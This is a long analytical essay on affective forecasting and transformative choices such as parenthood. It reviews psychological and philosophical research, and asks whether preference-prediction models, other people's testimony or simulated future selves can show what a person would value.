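Psychologists have measured how far people's predictions of their own feelings, called affective forecasts, differ from what they or others later report. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* summarises the usual findings that people can generally tell whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant but overestimate how strong their feelings will be and how long they will last.

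People make only small errors when they predict how they will feel on an ordinary day. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 people predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, on scales from 0 to 100. They overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points and their negative feelings by about 6, compared with ratings they gave during that day. When they predicted a whole week, they overestimated negative feelings by 16 points. They were fairly good at telling better days from worse ones, but a day forecast to be 10 points better than a person's usual was typically only about 3 points better.

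People can mispredict how satisfied they will be years after a major life event. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) used a long-running German survey to compare people's predictions of their life satisfaction in five years with what the same people reported five years later. According to idw's *Happiness research* (2019), a press release about the study, newlyweds had been too optimistic, and people who had been through negative events had been too pessimistic. Odermatt and Stutzer attribute at least part of the error to people not foreseeing how far they would adapt to marriage, widowhood, unemployment and disability.

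These people made their predictions in the first interview after the event. The widowed respondents already knew what losing a partner was like, but still misjudged how their lives would be five years later. Experience of the first months of an outcome is evidently a poor guide to the later years.

Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, tested Paul's argument more directly. If people find transformative experiences especially hard to imagine, they should be worse at predicting how happy they will be after one. Mathony and Messerli divided the studies in an earlier meta-analysis into those about transformative experiences, such as a serious illness, and those about other events, such as a football match. The average error was 0.706 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.697 for the others. On a nine-point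 happiness scale where people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, both errors would be about one point.

The two figures are very close, but the first comes from only four studies with 926 participants, while the second comes from 44 studies with 4,104. The statistical test compared the studies' average errors but treated every participant as a separate observation, even though the transformative group had only four averages. One more study with an unusual result could change the first figure considerably. The studies also measured happiness, which Paul thinks is only part of subjective value. The comparison is therefore decent evidence against a huge difference in accuracy, but weak evidence that there is no difference.

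Some of the error may come from the questions. Mathony and Messerli report an argument that people predict how they will feel about an event, but researchers later ask them how they feel in general. Someone who is still furious about losing an election may feel good overall. If this mismatch explains some of the error, 0.7 is too high for both kinds of experience.

Even if the errors are equal, people may still imagine transformative experiences poorly. In a poster about their study, Mathony and Messerli suggest that the same biases may distort both kinds of forecast, or that people remember familiar experiences inaccurately. Under either explanation, Ana's rating of parenthood would compare well with her ratings of familiar things only because those ratings are less accurate than they seemed.

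### Who has lived through the outcome

Ana has worked in both a library and a logistics firm, so she can draw on what each job was like when choosing between them. This is the best of three possible cases, although she may misremember the night calls, and a new post might differ from her old one. Asking her again, or asking about particular days, can partly address these problems.

Ana hasn't been a parent, so her own answers can't show how far D is from V. Millions of other people have been parents, and their reports are a separate source of evidence about V. How much we can learn about Ana from those reports depends on how similar she is to the people who gave them.

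In the third case, nobody has experienced the outcome. Examples are living to 200 and sensing magnetic fields through an implant. *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* applies Paul's argument to such changes. V may still exist here, but there is nobody with experience of the outcome to ask about it.

People will answer questions about such outcomes anyway. Reuter and Messerli asked 41 people to imagine that aliens had taken over the Earth and to choose between staying under alien rule and starting again on an unknown planet. The participants rated the same kinds of considerations as in the parenthood study. Imagining what the outcome would feel like had the highest average rating, 7.15 out of 10, although it wasn't reliably higher than all the others. So participants gave considerable weight to something they had almost no evidence about.

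### What values and analogies can support

Ana's general values give her some reasons for or against an outcome that nobody has lived through. She values her independence, so she can reject an implant that would let its manufacturer control her movements, whatever it feels like. She values painting, so she has a reason to want a longer life in which she could still paint. These judgements depend on facts about the outcome and on what she cares about now, and a model that had identified her values could be used to make them on her behalf. This is a practical advantage of the third grade of recovery, because a model that only predicts her answers to familiar questions would lack values to apply to the new outcome.

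But Ana's preferences depend on facts as well as values, and many of the facts about a new outcome are unknown. Living to 200 might give her another century with her friends, or she might outlive them all. A researcher can ask about each possibility separately, and "yes, if my friends can do it too" is more informative than a rating of 7. This works only for possibilities that someone has thought of, because Ana can't say how much she would mind a problem nobody has imagined. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that people facing a transformative choice should expect to discover possibilities they hadn't considered.

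Analogies with familiar experiences can narrow the range further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes research by Zimmerman and Ullman on how people judge unfamiliar things. Someone who has eaten green and red grapes can reasonably expect a yellow one to be similar. If she has never eaten a grape, she can use what she knows about other fruit. People may do something like this unprompted. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions data suggesting that they build the value of a new outcome from the values they already give to familiar ones.

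The grape analogy is safe because people have eaten many kinds of grape and found that they don't differ wildly. Even the Vegemite example relies on other people, since someone had to taste Vegemite to report that it resembles soy sauce. When nobody has had an experience, we can sometimes infer what it resembles from its causes. A chemist could measure the salt in a new spread and predict that it will taste salty, but we have no comparable measurement for predicting whether a 150-year-old would be bored.

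A fitted model hides this difficulty because it produces a number anyway. In an earlier example, Ana's choices between life stories gave weights of 2.0 on the logarithm of income and 0.04 on each year of life. With those weights, the extra 110 years from living to 200 instead of 90 add 4.4, as much as multiplying her income by nine. The model implies that she would be indifferent between living to 90 on €45,000 a year and living to 200 on €5,000. This assumes that a year still counts for the same amount at 170, which her answers don't test if all the lives she compared ended before 100.

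Analogies are weakest for a new sense. Cath thinks people can learn a lot about parenthood in advance, but she accepts that past experience may not be enough to imagine a sense they lack altogether. Ana might compare sensing a magnetic field to feeling a vibration, but she has no way of knowing whether the two are alike. *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal way to distinguish between what someone can work out from her existing knowledge and what only a new kind of experience can teach her.

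Ana's character gives her a little more evidence. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a woman who has lived in a black-and-white room all her life but finds almost every sight beautiful and loves anything new. She can reasonably expect to enjoy seeing red. If Ana is equally adventurous, she has some reason to expect to enjoy the implant. But the woman in the room also knows that billions of people see red every day without finding it unbearable, and Ana has no such knowledge about sensing magnetic fields.

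An enthusiastic answer about such an outcome may also express curiosity more than an estimate of how good it would be. Paul advises people facing transformative choices to decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like. When Reuter and Messerli asked people how they would decide whether to become a vampire, they gave the highest rating to whether they would be happy to become a different person (7.18), followed by imagined feelings (6.79). Kauppinen objects that finding out what an experience is like is worth too little to settle a major choice. In his example, discovering what parenthood is like is worth 10 units, while the experience itself could be worth anything from −100 to 100.

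Curiosity is a much better reason to make a choice that can be undone than one that can't. Ana might refuse a permanent implant but agree to wear a removable one for a month, since agreeing to the trial requires far less knowledge of what the implant would be like. A researcher who asked only about the permanent version would record a refusal and miss her interest in trying it. If she did try it, she would be the first person who could describe the experience to others.

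## Using the reports of people who have had the experience

Parents have described their experience in diaries, surveys and online forums, and language models have learned from far more of these accounts than Ana could read. How much the accounts reveal about the value parenthood would have for her depends on what testimony can convey and how closely she resembles the people who give it.

### What testimony can pass on

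Ana's friend Bea, another invented respondent, has a four-year-old. She tells Ana that parenthood means broken sleep and constant low-level worry, and that it is the best thing she has ever done. The first remark is a description of what parenthood is like, and the second is a verdict on how good it is. Ana has to combine the description with her own feelings about being tired and worried. She can use the verdict without any idea of what parenthood is like, but she has to assume that she would react much as Bea did.

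People's verdicts on an experience can be good evidence even if they don't describe it. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives customers an experience they have almost certainly never had. Thousands of people have tried it, and all of them greatly valued it. A newcomer doesn't know what happens inside, but she has an excellent reason to go in. Mixed verdicts help less. If half of the people who eat durian quite like it and half feel slightly sick, someone who has never tried it should think she is equally likely to have either reaction, and her decision will depend on how she feels about risk.

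Descriptions look less useful if Paul is right that nobody can learn what a new experience is like by being told. But Cath (2018) points out in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* that people constantly write and read such descriptions. Karl Marlantes, for example, fought in a war and wrote a book explaining what it was like, partly for young people who might go to war and politicians who might send them. Cath argues that readers of such a book can learn true answers to the question of what war is like, for instance that soldiers often feel guilt and shame. They still lack gold knowledge, which only going to war could give them.

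On this account, testimony can improve a listener's knowledge in two ways. It can give her more answers, as when someone who has read only about the guilt soldiers feel learns that they can also feel elation and comradeship. It can also raise bronze knowledge to silver by showing her which of her own experiences to draw on. Cath borrows an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which Emily imagines being in the cave that Oscar is exploring and starts to panic. She can use her own panic as a sample of his and think, "Oscar feels like this."

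Bea might similarly tell Ana that worrying about a toddler near a road is like waiting for news of a parent in hospital. If Ana has waited for such news, she learns something about parenthood that she wouldn't have learned from a list of adjectives. But the comparison is only as good as Bea's judgement that the two feelings are alike, and Bea knows only her own experience of each.

### One stranger's verdict against one's own forecast

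Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested whether people predict their reaction to an experience better from another person's report of it than by imagining it themselves. In their first experiment, female students went on five-minute speed dates with male students and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 100. Before her date, each woman predicted her rating, using either the man's photograph and a short profile, which included details such as his height and favourite film, or only another woman's rating of a date with the same man.

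The other woman's rating reduced prediction error by 49% compared with the photograph and profile, according to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009). In the second experiment, students wrote a story and predicted how they would feel if a peer who had read it gave them the least flattering of three personality types. One group read descriptions of the types. The other group saw only how a fellow student had felt after being given that type, and their errors were 63% smaller.

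Even so, 84% of the women thought a photograph and profile would help them more with a future date. According to a National Science Foundation summary of follow-up research, the results held up in a Korean sample, and people expected friends' reports to be more useful than strangers', though the two were equally useful.

These effects are large, but the experiments were small, with 25 women in the first analysis and 88 students in the second. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that every woman in the dating study had seen both kinds of information before her date. This made the dates comparable, but another woman's high rating may have disposed some participants to like the man, which would make predictions based on that rating look more accurate than they were. In the second experiment, everyone was predicting a reaction to the same bad news.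 Students could learn roughly how people take it from one other student's reaction, and the average reaction would probably have been at least as good a guide.

Another person's verdict on an experience predicts your reaction better than your own imagination does when people react similarly and imagine their reactions badly, and worse when the opposite is true. The researchers state this condition in a passage that Bownds (2009) reproduces in a blog post of the same title. In the earlier example, Ana imagined parenthood as a 6 but would have rated it an 8. Suppose that a typical parent's rating is 1.5 points away from the average for all parents. Two parents chosen at random then typically differ by about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), because each of them may be some way from the average. Ana's error of 2 points is therefore about the error she should expect from using a random parent's rating,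 while the average of many parents' ratings would typically be off by only 1.5. If parents' ratings varied twice as much, she would do better to trust her own estimate.

In everyday life, people rarely learn how others felt about an experience without also learning something about the experience itself. In *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) asked 591 people, nearly all students, to imagine being diagnosed with a condition and predict how happy they would be a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. One group read a description of kidney failure and dialysis. A second group learned only that ten people living with the unnamed condition reported an average happiness of 6.5, and a third group received both pieces of information. The group given only the average predicted the most happiness, though still less than 6.5. The group given only the description predicted the least,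 and the group given both fell in between.

Nobody in the study fell ill, so Walsh and Ayton had to treat 6.5 as the right answer for everyone. A later study found that people relied no more on a larger group of patients than on a smaller one. This suggests that statistical caution doesn't explain the result, though a student could reasonably doubt that ten strangers are a good guide to her own future. By contrast, if a model's training data include how people later felt, fitting gives other people's reports whatever weight makes the predictions most accurate.

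### Putting Bea's ratings on Ana's scale

All of this assumes that one person's 8 means the same as another's. The earlier discussion of choices and ratings gave reasons to doubt that, and the problem is severe for utilities. Villiger, following the philosopher Isaacs, points out that Ana can't use other people's utilities by themselves, because the zero and unit of each person's scale are arbitrary. To use Bea's, she needs two anchors, which are points on Bea's scale that she can match to points on her own.

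Suppose Bea rates a night out 2, a promotion 6 and parenthood 10. Ana, who uses bigger numbers, rates a night out 20 and a promotion 40. If a night out and a promotion are each worth the same to both of them, the gap between the two is 4 points for Bea and 20 for Ana, so one of Bea's points equals 5 of Ana's. Bea rates parenthood 8 points above a night out, so it comes to 20 + 8 × 5 = 60 on Ana's scale.

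But Ana may care more about promotions than Bea does. If Ana's promotion is worth as much to her as something Bea would rate 8, then 6 of Bea's points equal 20 of Ana's, and parenthood comes to only about 47.

| Bea's rating | On Ana's scale, if her promotion matches Bea's 6 | On Ana's scale, if it matches Bea's 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (night out) | 20 | 20 |
| 6 (promotion) | 40 | 33 |
| 8 | 50 | 40 |
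| 10 (parenthood) | 60 | 47 |

The error grows with distance from the correct anchor. It is 7 points for Bea's promotion and 13 for parenthood, and transformative outcomes are likely to lie well beyond any familiar anchor. If the night out is the only anchor, parenthood's value could be 21 or 2,000.

Even with perfect anchors, the 60 is the value of parenthood to Bea, expressed in Ana's units. It would be the value to Ana only if Ana reacted to parenthood as Bea did.

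According to Villiger, usable anchors don't seem to exist. Biology seems to provide only a shared ranking of outcomes. Gilbert and colleagues argue that people everywhere react alike to many things, preferring warmth to cold and a full stomach to hunger, but this isn't good evidence that the difference between hunger and a full stomach matters equally to everyone. Labels such as "liked" and "extremely liked" have the same weaknesses as other ratings, and Villiger adds that how much someone likes an outcome is only part of its value.

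Comparing ratios of differences in value partly avoids this problem. On Bea's scale, the step from a night out to parenthood is twice the step from a night out to a promotion, and that ratio stays the same if she changes her zero or her unit. If the ratio is also 2 for Ana, parenthood is worth 60 to her, and we can work this out without comparing the strength of her feelings with Bea's. This is still a guess about Ana, but researchers could test such guesses on people who rated nights out and promotions before having a child, then rated both again, along with parenthood, afterwards. They would need to check for changes in how people use the scale, which Walsh and Ayton mention as a known difficulty with before-and-after designs. For example, a new parent might lower her rating of promotions only because she has discovered something better to put at the top of the scale.

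### Who has the experience and who describes it

The parents who could advise Ana are not a random sample of people like her. Imagine 100 women who match her on everything a survey records. If they had children, 60 of them would rate parenthood an 8 and the other 40 would rate it a 4. Suppose 50 of the first group have children and only 10 of the second do. The average rating among the parents is then 7.3, while the 40 who remain childless would have given an average of 5. A model trained on the parents' ratings would predict 7.3 for all of these women, including those who stayed childless for good reason, and surveying more parents wouldn't correct the error.

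This kind of selection happens only if people can partly foresee how they would respond to parenthood. If Paul is right that they can't, parents' reports are a better guide for childless people. People may also choose parenthood because their circumstances make it easier, such as having a reliable partner, but a model can adjust for those circumstances if the survey recorded them.

Not every parent describes the experience, either. If 40% of the 50 contented parents write about it online and 10% of the 10 discontented ones do, readers will find 20 happy accounts for every unhappy one, although contented parents outnumber discontented ones only five to one. A forum where parents go for help could instead overrepresent the discontented. A language model trained on such text has no direct evidence about the parents who didn't write.

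People who do describe their experience may have reasons not to be fully candid. Bea can't undo her decision, and it would be painful to think of it as a mistake. She also wouldn't want her daughter to read that it was one. Ana might learn more by asking about a specific recent day, such as last Tuesday, than by asking whether the decision was worth it.

Memory causes further errors. Walsh and Ayton cite research showing that people misremember how they felt and tend to recall unusual moments. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy*, Gilbert therefore advises asking someone whose experience is recent, such as a passenger who has just left a cruise ship. This is easy for cruises, but someone who has just become a parent can't describe what it is like to have a ten-year-old.

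### How patients, former patients and the public rate illness

Health researchers have studied these problems more closely than most, because they can ask people with a condition, people who have recovered from it and people who never had it to value the same thing. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes one method, the time trade-off. People with colostomies (surgical openings in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag) were asked to imagine that they had ten years to live, and to say how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months.

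Someone who gives that answer values 120 months with a colostomy as much as 102 months without one. If each month counts equally, life with a colostomy is worth 102/120, or 0.85, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. The method supplies the two anchors that Villiger says are missing, but only by setting death at 0 and full health at 1 for everyone, so two people can both score 0.85 even if one cares far more than the other about being alive and well.

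One way to value a state of health is to ask former patients, who have lived both with the condition and without it. *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* is a book chapter on this approach. In *Misremembering colostomies*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 people who had received colostomies, 100 of whom had since had them reversed, along with 567 members of the public. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and their valuations were close to those of the public.

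Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients were mostly applying a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them, rather than recalling how they had felt. This may be right, but a later study by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, *Happily Hopeless*, offers another possible explanation. It followed 107 patients for six months, starting a week after surgery. Those with permanent colostomies adapted, while those who expected a reversal did not. The former patients had all had reversible colostomies, so some may have correctly remembered being unhappy.

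How a model should use these reports depends on which explanation is correct. If former patients misremember, researchers should prefer reports from people who still have the condition. If waiting for a reversal makes life with a colostomy worse, former patients are accurately reporting what a temporary colostomy is like. A dataset that doesn't separate their reports from those of people with permanent colostomies would then mislead anyone whose own colostomy would be permanent.

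A model also can't correct the public's ratings by raising them all. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people with pain rated life with pain lower than people without pain did. The researchers had expected this because pain has no clear outward sign, so others can easily underestimate it.

Some disagreement between patients and the public may come from how they interpret the rating scale rather than from a mistake about the illness. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, point out that people who rate a condition must also decide what the scale means. Patients and healthy people may start from different reference points, and differences between conditions far from one's own tend to look small. A healthy person might give two serious illnesses nearly the same rating, while a patient who has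 had both rates them far apart.

### Adaptation and misjudgement

People with kidney failure or paraplegia report moods fairly close to those of healthy people, and much better than healthy people expect. Loewenstein and Ubel explain this mainly by adaptation, which they say is neither universal nor complete. They argue that the condition takes away something valuable even when people's moods recover. They point to the colostomy patients, whose moods were good but who would still have given up 18 months of life for a cure. Mood leaves out things people care about, such as meaning and being able to do things, even things they never do. A model trained only on patients' moods might give very little weight to paraplegia.

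Researchers speak of a "disability paradox" because many people with serious disabilities say their lives are good. Reynolds argues in *Against Intuitive Horribleness* that this is a paradox only for someone who already assumes such lives must be bad, and that the assumption is what needs explaining. As with blindness, outsiders tend to picture the accident or the amputation and not the decades that follow. Research Reynolds cites finds that the first two or three years after traumatic paralysis can be very hard, but that many people later come to enjoy their lives. In another study, most wheelchair users experienced the chair as a source of freedom. Much of what goes badly comes from stigma and from buildings designed for people who walk.

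Both accounts predict that someone ten years after a spinal injury will report a better life than Ana would expect. They differ over what that report shows. If the person has got used to a real loss, their contentment is evidence partly about them and only partly about paraplegia. If outsiders were wrong all along, the report is straightforward evidence that life with paraplegia can be good.

A wheelchair user might give up years of life for a cure because the shops on her street have steps and employers keep turning her down, so her willingness to do so may not support the first account. Researchers could check by also asking how much time she would give up to live in a city without such barriers. If she would give up nearly as much as for the cure, most of the loss would come from her surroundings. The 18-month figure can't resolve this question because it concerns colostomies.

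Each account may be right about some conditions. Reynolds accepts that neuropathic pain, which comes from damaged nerves, could in itself make a life go worse. This fits the finding that people with pain rate life with it lower than others do. Reynolds also doesn't treat any one person's testimony as the final word. Both accounts rule out using Ana's own unaided picture of paralysis to measure how good her life would be.

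### Whose values a prediction rests on

Suppose a model has overcome the problems of scale, selection and memory, and predicts that parenthood would be an 8 for Ana. Villiger argues that the 8 still isn't based on her own values concerning parenthood. The model may have used her diary, her messages and the number of baby videos she watches, but it needs a generalisation to turn these into a rating, such as that people who watch more baby videos tend to value parenthood more. That generalisation comes from other people, so Ana's data only place her in a narrower reference class. Villiger makes the same objection to personalised patient preference predictors.

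Some generalisations come from one person's own record. If Ana has always chosen vanilla ice cream over strawberry, a model can predict that she will do so again. She has no such record for parenthood. The model might instead learn that whenever she wrote warmly about an option, she went on to enjoy it. But Villiger asks why warm words about an outcome should predict its value if she couldn't assess that value when she wrote them.

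A prediction about an outcome Ana hasn't lived through can rest on her reference class's values about that outcome or on her own values about other things. Villiger asks how she should decide if the two support different choices.

One reply is that every prediction generalises, so only accuracy matters. Even the vanilla prediction depends on the assumption that tastes in ice cream usually last, which we know partly from other people. Similarly, an anaesthetist can work out the right dose for Ana from studies of other patients. Villiger answers that even if the predicted values were accurate, we still wouldn't know whether they belonged to Ana as she is or to the person she would become. That is a further problem, but it doesn't rule out using data from other parents as evidence about her, so the reply seems right on that point.

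It does need accurate predictions, however, and there is little reason yet to expect much accuracy about individuals. If parents' ratings typically differ from their average by 2 points, and Ana's records explain a tenth of the variation, the typical error drops only to 1.9 points. If they explained half of it, the error would still be 1.4. Even on ordinary survey questions, simulations often missed most of how a person differed from others. Villiger also notes that how parenthood changes someone depends on the particular child, and Ana's diary can't show what her child would be like.

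Accuracy can also help decide which kind of prediction to trust when the two conflict. Suppose Ana's love of free evenings suggests a 4, while parents who resemble her report an average of 8. Researchers could make both predictions for people who are about to have children, then check which is closer to the ratings those people give some years later. If the predictions from parents' reports were closer, Ana would have a reason to rely on them more, though the test would cover only people who had children.

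Ana would still not learn from a successful forecast why parenthood would be good for her, so the forecast would achieve the first grade of recovery but not the third. Parents' descriptions can help her understand this better than their verdicts can. Bea can tell Ana which evenings she would lose and what it is like to teach a small child to draw, and Ana can weigh these by what she already cares about. She would then be applying her own values to parenthood, so combining those values with parents' descriptions avoids the dilemma as Villiger states it.

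This approach only partly avoids the problem. If Paul is right that nobody can feel a parent's attachment to her own child in advance, Ana has no settled view about it and has to rely on other people's verdicts. The parts of an experience may also change in combination. Being woken at night by a baby she loves may be very different from being woken by a neighbour's party, even if she loses the same amount of sleep. A model that kept the two kinds of evidence separate could at least show Ana how much of its prediction came from her own priorities and how much from other parents' ratings.

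A language model could also speak to Ana as a version of herself who has had a child. Villiger doubts that such a digital twin would help, because it only simulates having been a parent. Its words might read just like Bea's, but any experience behind them would be that of the parents in its training data, and Ana couldn't ask those parents whether they had once been anything like her.

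## Outcomes that change what a person values

Ana might not be able to decide whether to have a child even with a perfect description of parenthood, because having one could change what she cares about. She might know exactly how she would spend her evenings and still value them differently once she was a parent. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences or values.

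A change in what a person values is different from learning what something is like. Someone who tries durian learns about a flavour, but her priorities stay the same. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a case in which a person's priorities change instead. Erik's pension scheme offers him a free trip to a theme park when he is 90 if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would enjoy the trip enormously today, but he expects to have lost his taste for excitement by then.

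### Opposite advice

Suppose Ana gives an evening out a value of 8 and a family evening a value of 3. She has spent enough time at Bea's house to know what both are like. She expects these values to swap if she has a child, and nearly all her evenings would then be family evenings. Suppose also that nothing else matters to her decision.

| | Ana now | Ana as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Evening out | 8 | 3 |
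| Family evening | 3 | 8 |

Suppose a woman's present values favour staying childless by 5 points, but if she became a parent, her values would favour having the child by 5 points. Pettigrew, who struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt, saw friends' values change in this way when they became parents. They liked their old friends as much as before, but came to value time with their child more.

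Ana will be glad of her choice whether she has the child or stays childless and keeps her present values. Her evenings will be worth 8 to her in both cases, so her later gladness doesn't show that she should have the child.

Pettigrew's example of Deborah shows how badly this reasoning can go wrong. Deborah has a virus that would very probably cause a child she conceived now to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove that risk. If she conceives now, she will love that child and prefer having had it to having had any other. But she would be just as glad of the child she could have later, and she now strongly prefers to wait, so she should wait.

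### Weighting past, present and future selves

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for the group. The present self uses its own beliefs about what is likely to happen, but takes a weighted average of all the selves' values. Each self scores the life that would result from the choice.

Let w be the total weight on selves with Ana's present values. The childless life scores 8, because every self in it values evenings out at 8. The life with a child scores 3w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − 5w. The childless life therefore scores higher unless w is zero, even though the two sets of values disagree by equal amounts.

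Parenthood can score higher only if Ana would value her evenings more as a parent than she would if childless. If family evenings would be worth 10 to her as a parent, the life with a child scores 10 − 7w, where w is the weight on her present values. That is above the childless life's score of 8 when w is below about 29%. If Ana has a child at 34 and counts every year from 18 to 84 equally, her present values cover 16 of the 66 years. This makes w 24%, and parenthood scores 8.3. If she gives each year as a parent half as much weight, w rises to 39% and parenthood scores only 7.3.

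Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on these weights. He suggests giving more weight to selves closely connected to the present one, for example through shared memories or values. He also thinks a past self can deserve weight if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self. In his view, equal weights are allowed but not required, because they can alienate someone from her own decisions.

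The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections from Paul. First, Pettigrew treats Ana's future selves like other people, although she is asking who she herself will become. Second, his method requires comparing the strength of her values before and after the change. This is the same problem as matching Bea's scale to Ana's, except that both scales belong to one person. If a 10 on Ana's scale as a parent is worth only 8 on her present scale, no choice of weights can make parenthood the better option.

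### Big decisions and the wish to discover

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that such calculations work at all for life-changing choices. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Oxford University Press (2021) illustrates small decisions with picking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes, where deliberating would be pointless. Big decisions change the person making them, including the values that would have to guide the choice.

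Ullmann-Margalit advises people to be reasonable about big decisions rather than look for the best option. They can leave their old life more gradually and keep a way back, as couples do when they live together before marrying. This advice is sensible, but nobody can have a child on a trial basis. Gradual steps can also change a person's values. Each step may look good by the values she has when she takes it, even if she would have refused the final result at the start. When someone's present and future values favour the same option, it is hard to see why she couldn't rationally choose it, however big the decision.

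Paul proposes that Ana ask whether she wants to discover who she would become, which is a question she can answer now. But Villiger reports the objection that if the unknown experience of parenthood could outweigh all her other reasons, as Paul holds, it could outweigh the value of discovery too. The proposal also doesn't help with a choice between two transformative options. If Ana were deciding between having a child and entering a convent, she would discover a new life either way and would need some other reason to prefer one. Her curiosity is also a present preference, so deciding by it gives no weight to the values she would have as a parent.

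### Why more data can't set the weights

Preference data can help with some of Ana's numbers. Researchers could survey people before and after they have children to estimate how often priorities change, and by how much. These estimates could affect her decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that her values wouldn't change, leaving her with years of evenings she values at 3. If each year counts equally, the expected score for having a child falls from 8.3 to 7.2, below the score for staying childless.

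But no survey can supply w. Even if 9,000 out of 10,000 parents said that a parent's values should count for more, childless people might say the opposite. To combine their answers, researchers would have to decide how much each group's opinion should count, which is the question they were trying to answer. They could let Ana choose the weights, and there is a good moral reason to do so because it is her life, but her answer would still come from her present values.

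Developers can set the weights without noticing. A model trained to predict what Ana would choose today gives all the weight to her present values, while one trained to predict how satisfied parents are gives it all to the values people have after becoming parents. Testing predictions against the ratings parents give years later also gives all the weight to those later values. More data makes each model better at its own task, but the two may still recommend different choices.

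### Transformative treatments

Satisfaction after an event is weak evidence about the values someone had before it. Paul and Healy (2018), in *Transformative Treatments*, imagine an experiment in which a vampire bites a random selection of students. Few of them wanted to be vampires beforehand, but afterwards all the bitten students report richer lives and no wish to go back. The results would be the same whether the bite revealed a preference the students had always had or replaced their old preferences with new ones.

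In the story, we know that vampire bites replace people's preferences, but real cases are less clear. Paul and Healy discuss research on whether studying economics makes people more selfish. Suppose a randomised trial found that it does. The course might have indoctrinated the students, or it might have helped them see what they wanted all along. Researchers could group students by how selfish they were at the start, but this would only show who changed most. Asking the students wouldn't settle which had happened either, since an indoctrinated student may sincerely say that the course helped her see what she wanted.

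The same problem affects medical decisions. Suppose a man says he would refuse any treatment that would leave him paralysed, but doctors treat him anyway, and two years later he is glad to be alive. He may have been wrong about what paralysis would be like, in which case the treatment may have served his earlier values. Or living with paralysis may have changed his values. His satisfaction fits both explanations, so by itself it doesn't show that the treatment served his earlier values.

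Paul and Healy also argue that a transformative treatment makes the control group unsuitable for comparison, because the treated people have in effect become a new population. This seems too strong as a general claim, since random assignment can still show that a treatment raised people's reported satisfaction, though not whether it served their original values. Researchers could partly test whether it served those values by asking patients beforehand what they would count as a good result, such as seeing friends every week, and later checking whether it happened. This wouldn't rely on satisfaction afterwards, but it would miss any aims the patients couldn't put into words.

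Governments face a similar difficulty with nudges, policies that steer people towards an option while leaving them free to choose another. A common test of a nudge is whether the people it affects judge themselves better off. Pettigrew discusses the worry that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values.

### Predictors that change preferences

A model can also become more accurate by changing the person it makes predictions about. Villiger credits this point to the philosopher Sharadin and illustrates it with film recommendations. Suppose a streaming service predicts that Ana will rate crime dramas 8, and she gives the first one 5. The service could lower its prediction to 5, or it could keep recommending crime dramas until she likes them enough to rate them 8. Either way, the error falls from 3 points to zero, so the accuracy figures look the same.

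Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure to them. Villiger adds that viewers often accept a recommendation that is good enough because searching for a better film takes time, so they keep watching what the service suggests. This makes it plausible that recommendations change what viewers like, but it doesn't show how often they do.

Developers could test for it by saving their early predictions and withholding recommendations from a random group of users. If only the users who received recommendations moved towards the saved predictions, the recommendations probably caused the change. But Paul and Healy's problem would remain, because Ana might already have had an undiscovered taste for crime dramas.

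The effect matters more if a model advises people how to live. Suppose one model predicts Ana would be happy as a parent and recommends having a child, while another predicts she would be happy childless and recommends that. In the original example, either prediction would come true if she followed the advice, because her evenings would be worth 8 to her either way. So even if every user were satisfied, that wouldn't show that either model had given her good advice.

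### Conversations with a simulated future self

Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, tested whether talking to a simulated future self affects people's decisions. They recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 in the United States. Each participant named two options in a real decision they were unsure about and said which they leaned towards. Most of the decisions were about education, work or moving. Participants also described the life they hoped to have in 30 years.

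The researchers used a photograph and a voice recording to create talking avatars of each participant, 30 years older. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each avatar's memories of having taken one of the options and generated its replies. Participants talked to one, two or three avatars for about seven to ten minutes in total. The third avatar represented a new option that the model had devised. For someone choosing between medicine and engineering, this might be a career as a bioengineering professor. A control group thought about their decisions as they usually would.

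| Avatars | Change measured | With avatars | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Option B only | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | Switched to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and a new option C | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The paper's abstract says that single avatars significantly increased switching, but neither result reached the usual threshold for significance. The groups were also small. The 18.4% is seven of 38 people, compared with three of 37 in the control group. Even if the avatar had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise about one time in six. The paper reports a probability of 0.068, which is lower than those counts give. There is stronger evidence that people changed their minds more often after talking to two avatars, and that some adopted the new option. But the control group never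 heard the model's suggestion, so the last row doesn't show that people needed an avatar to be interested in it.

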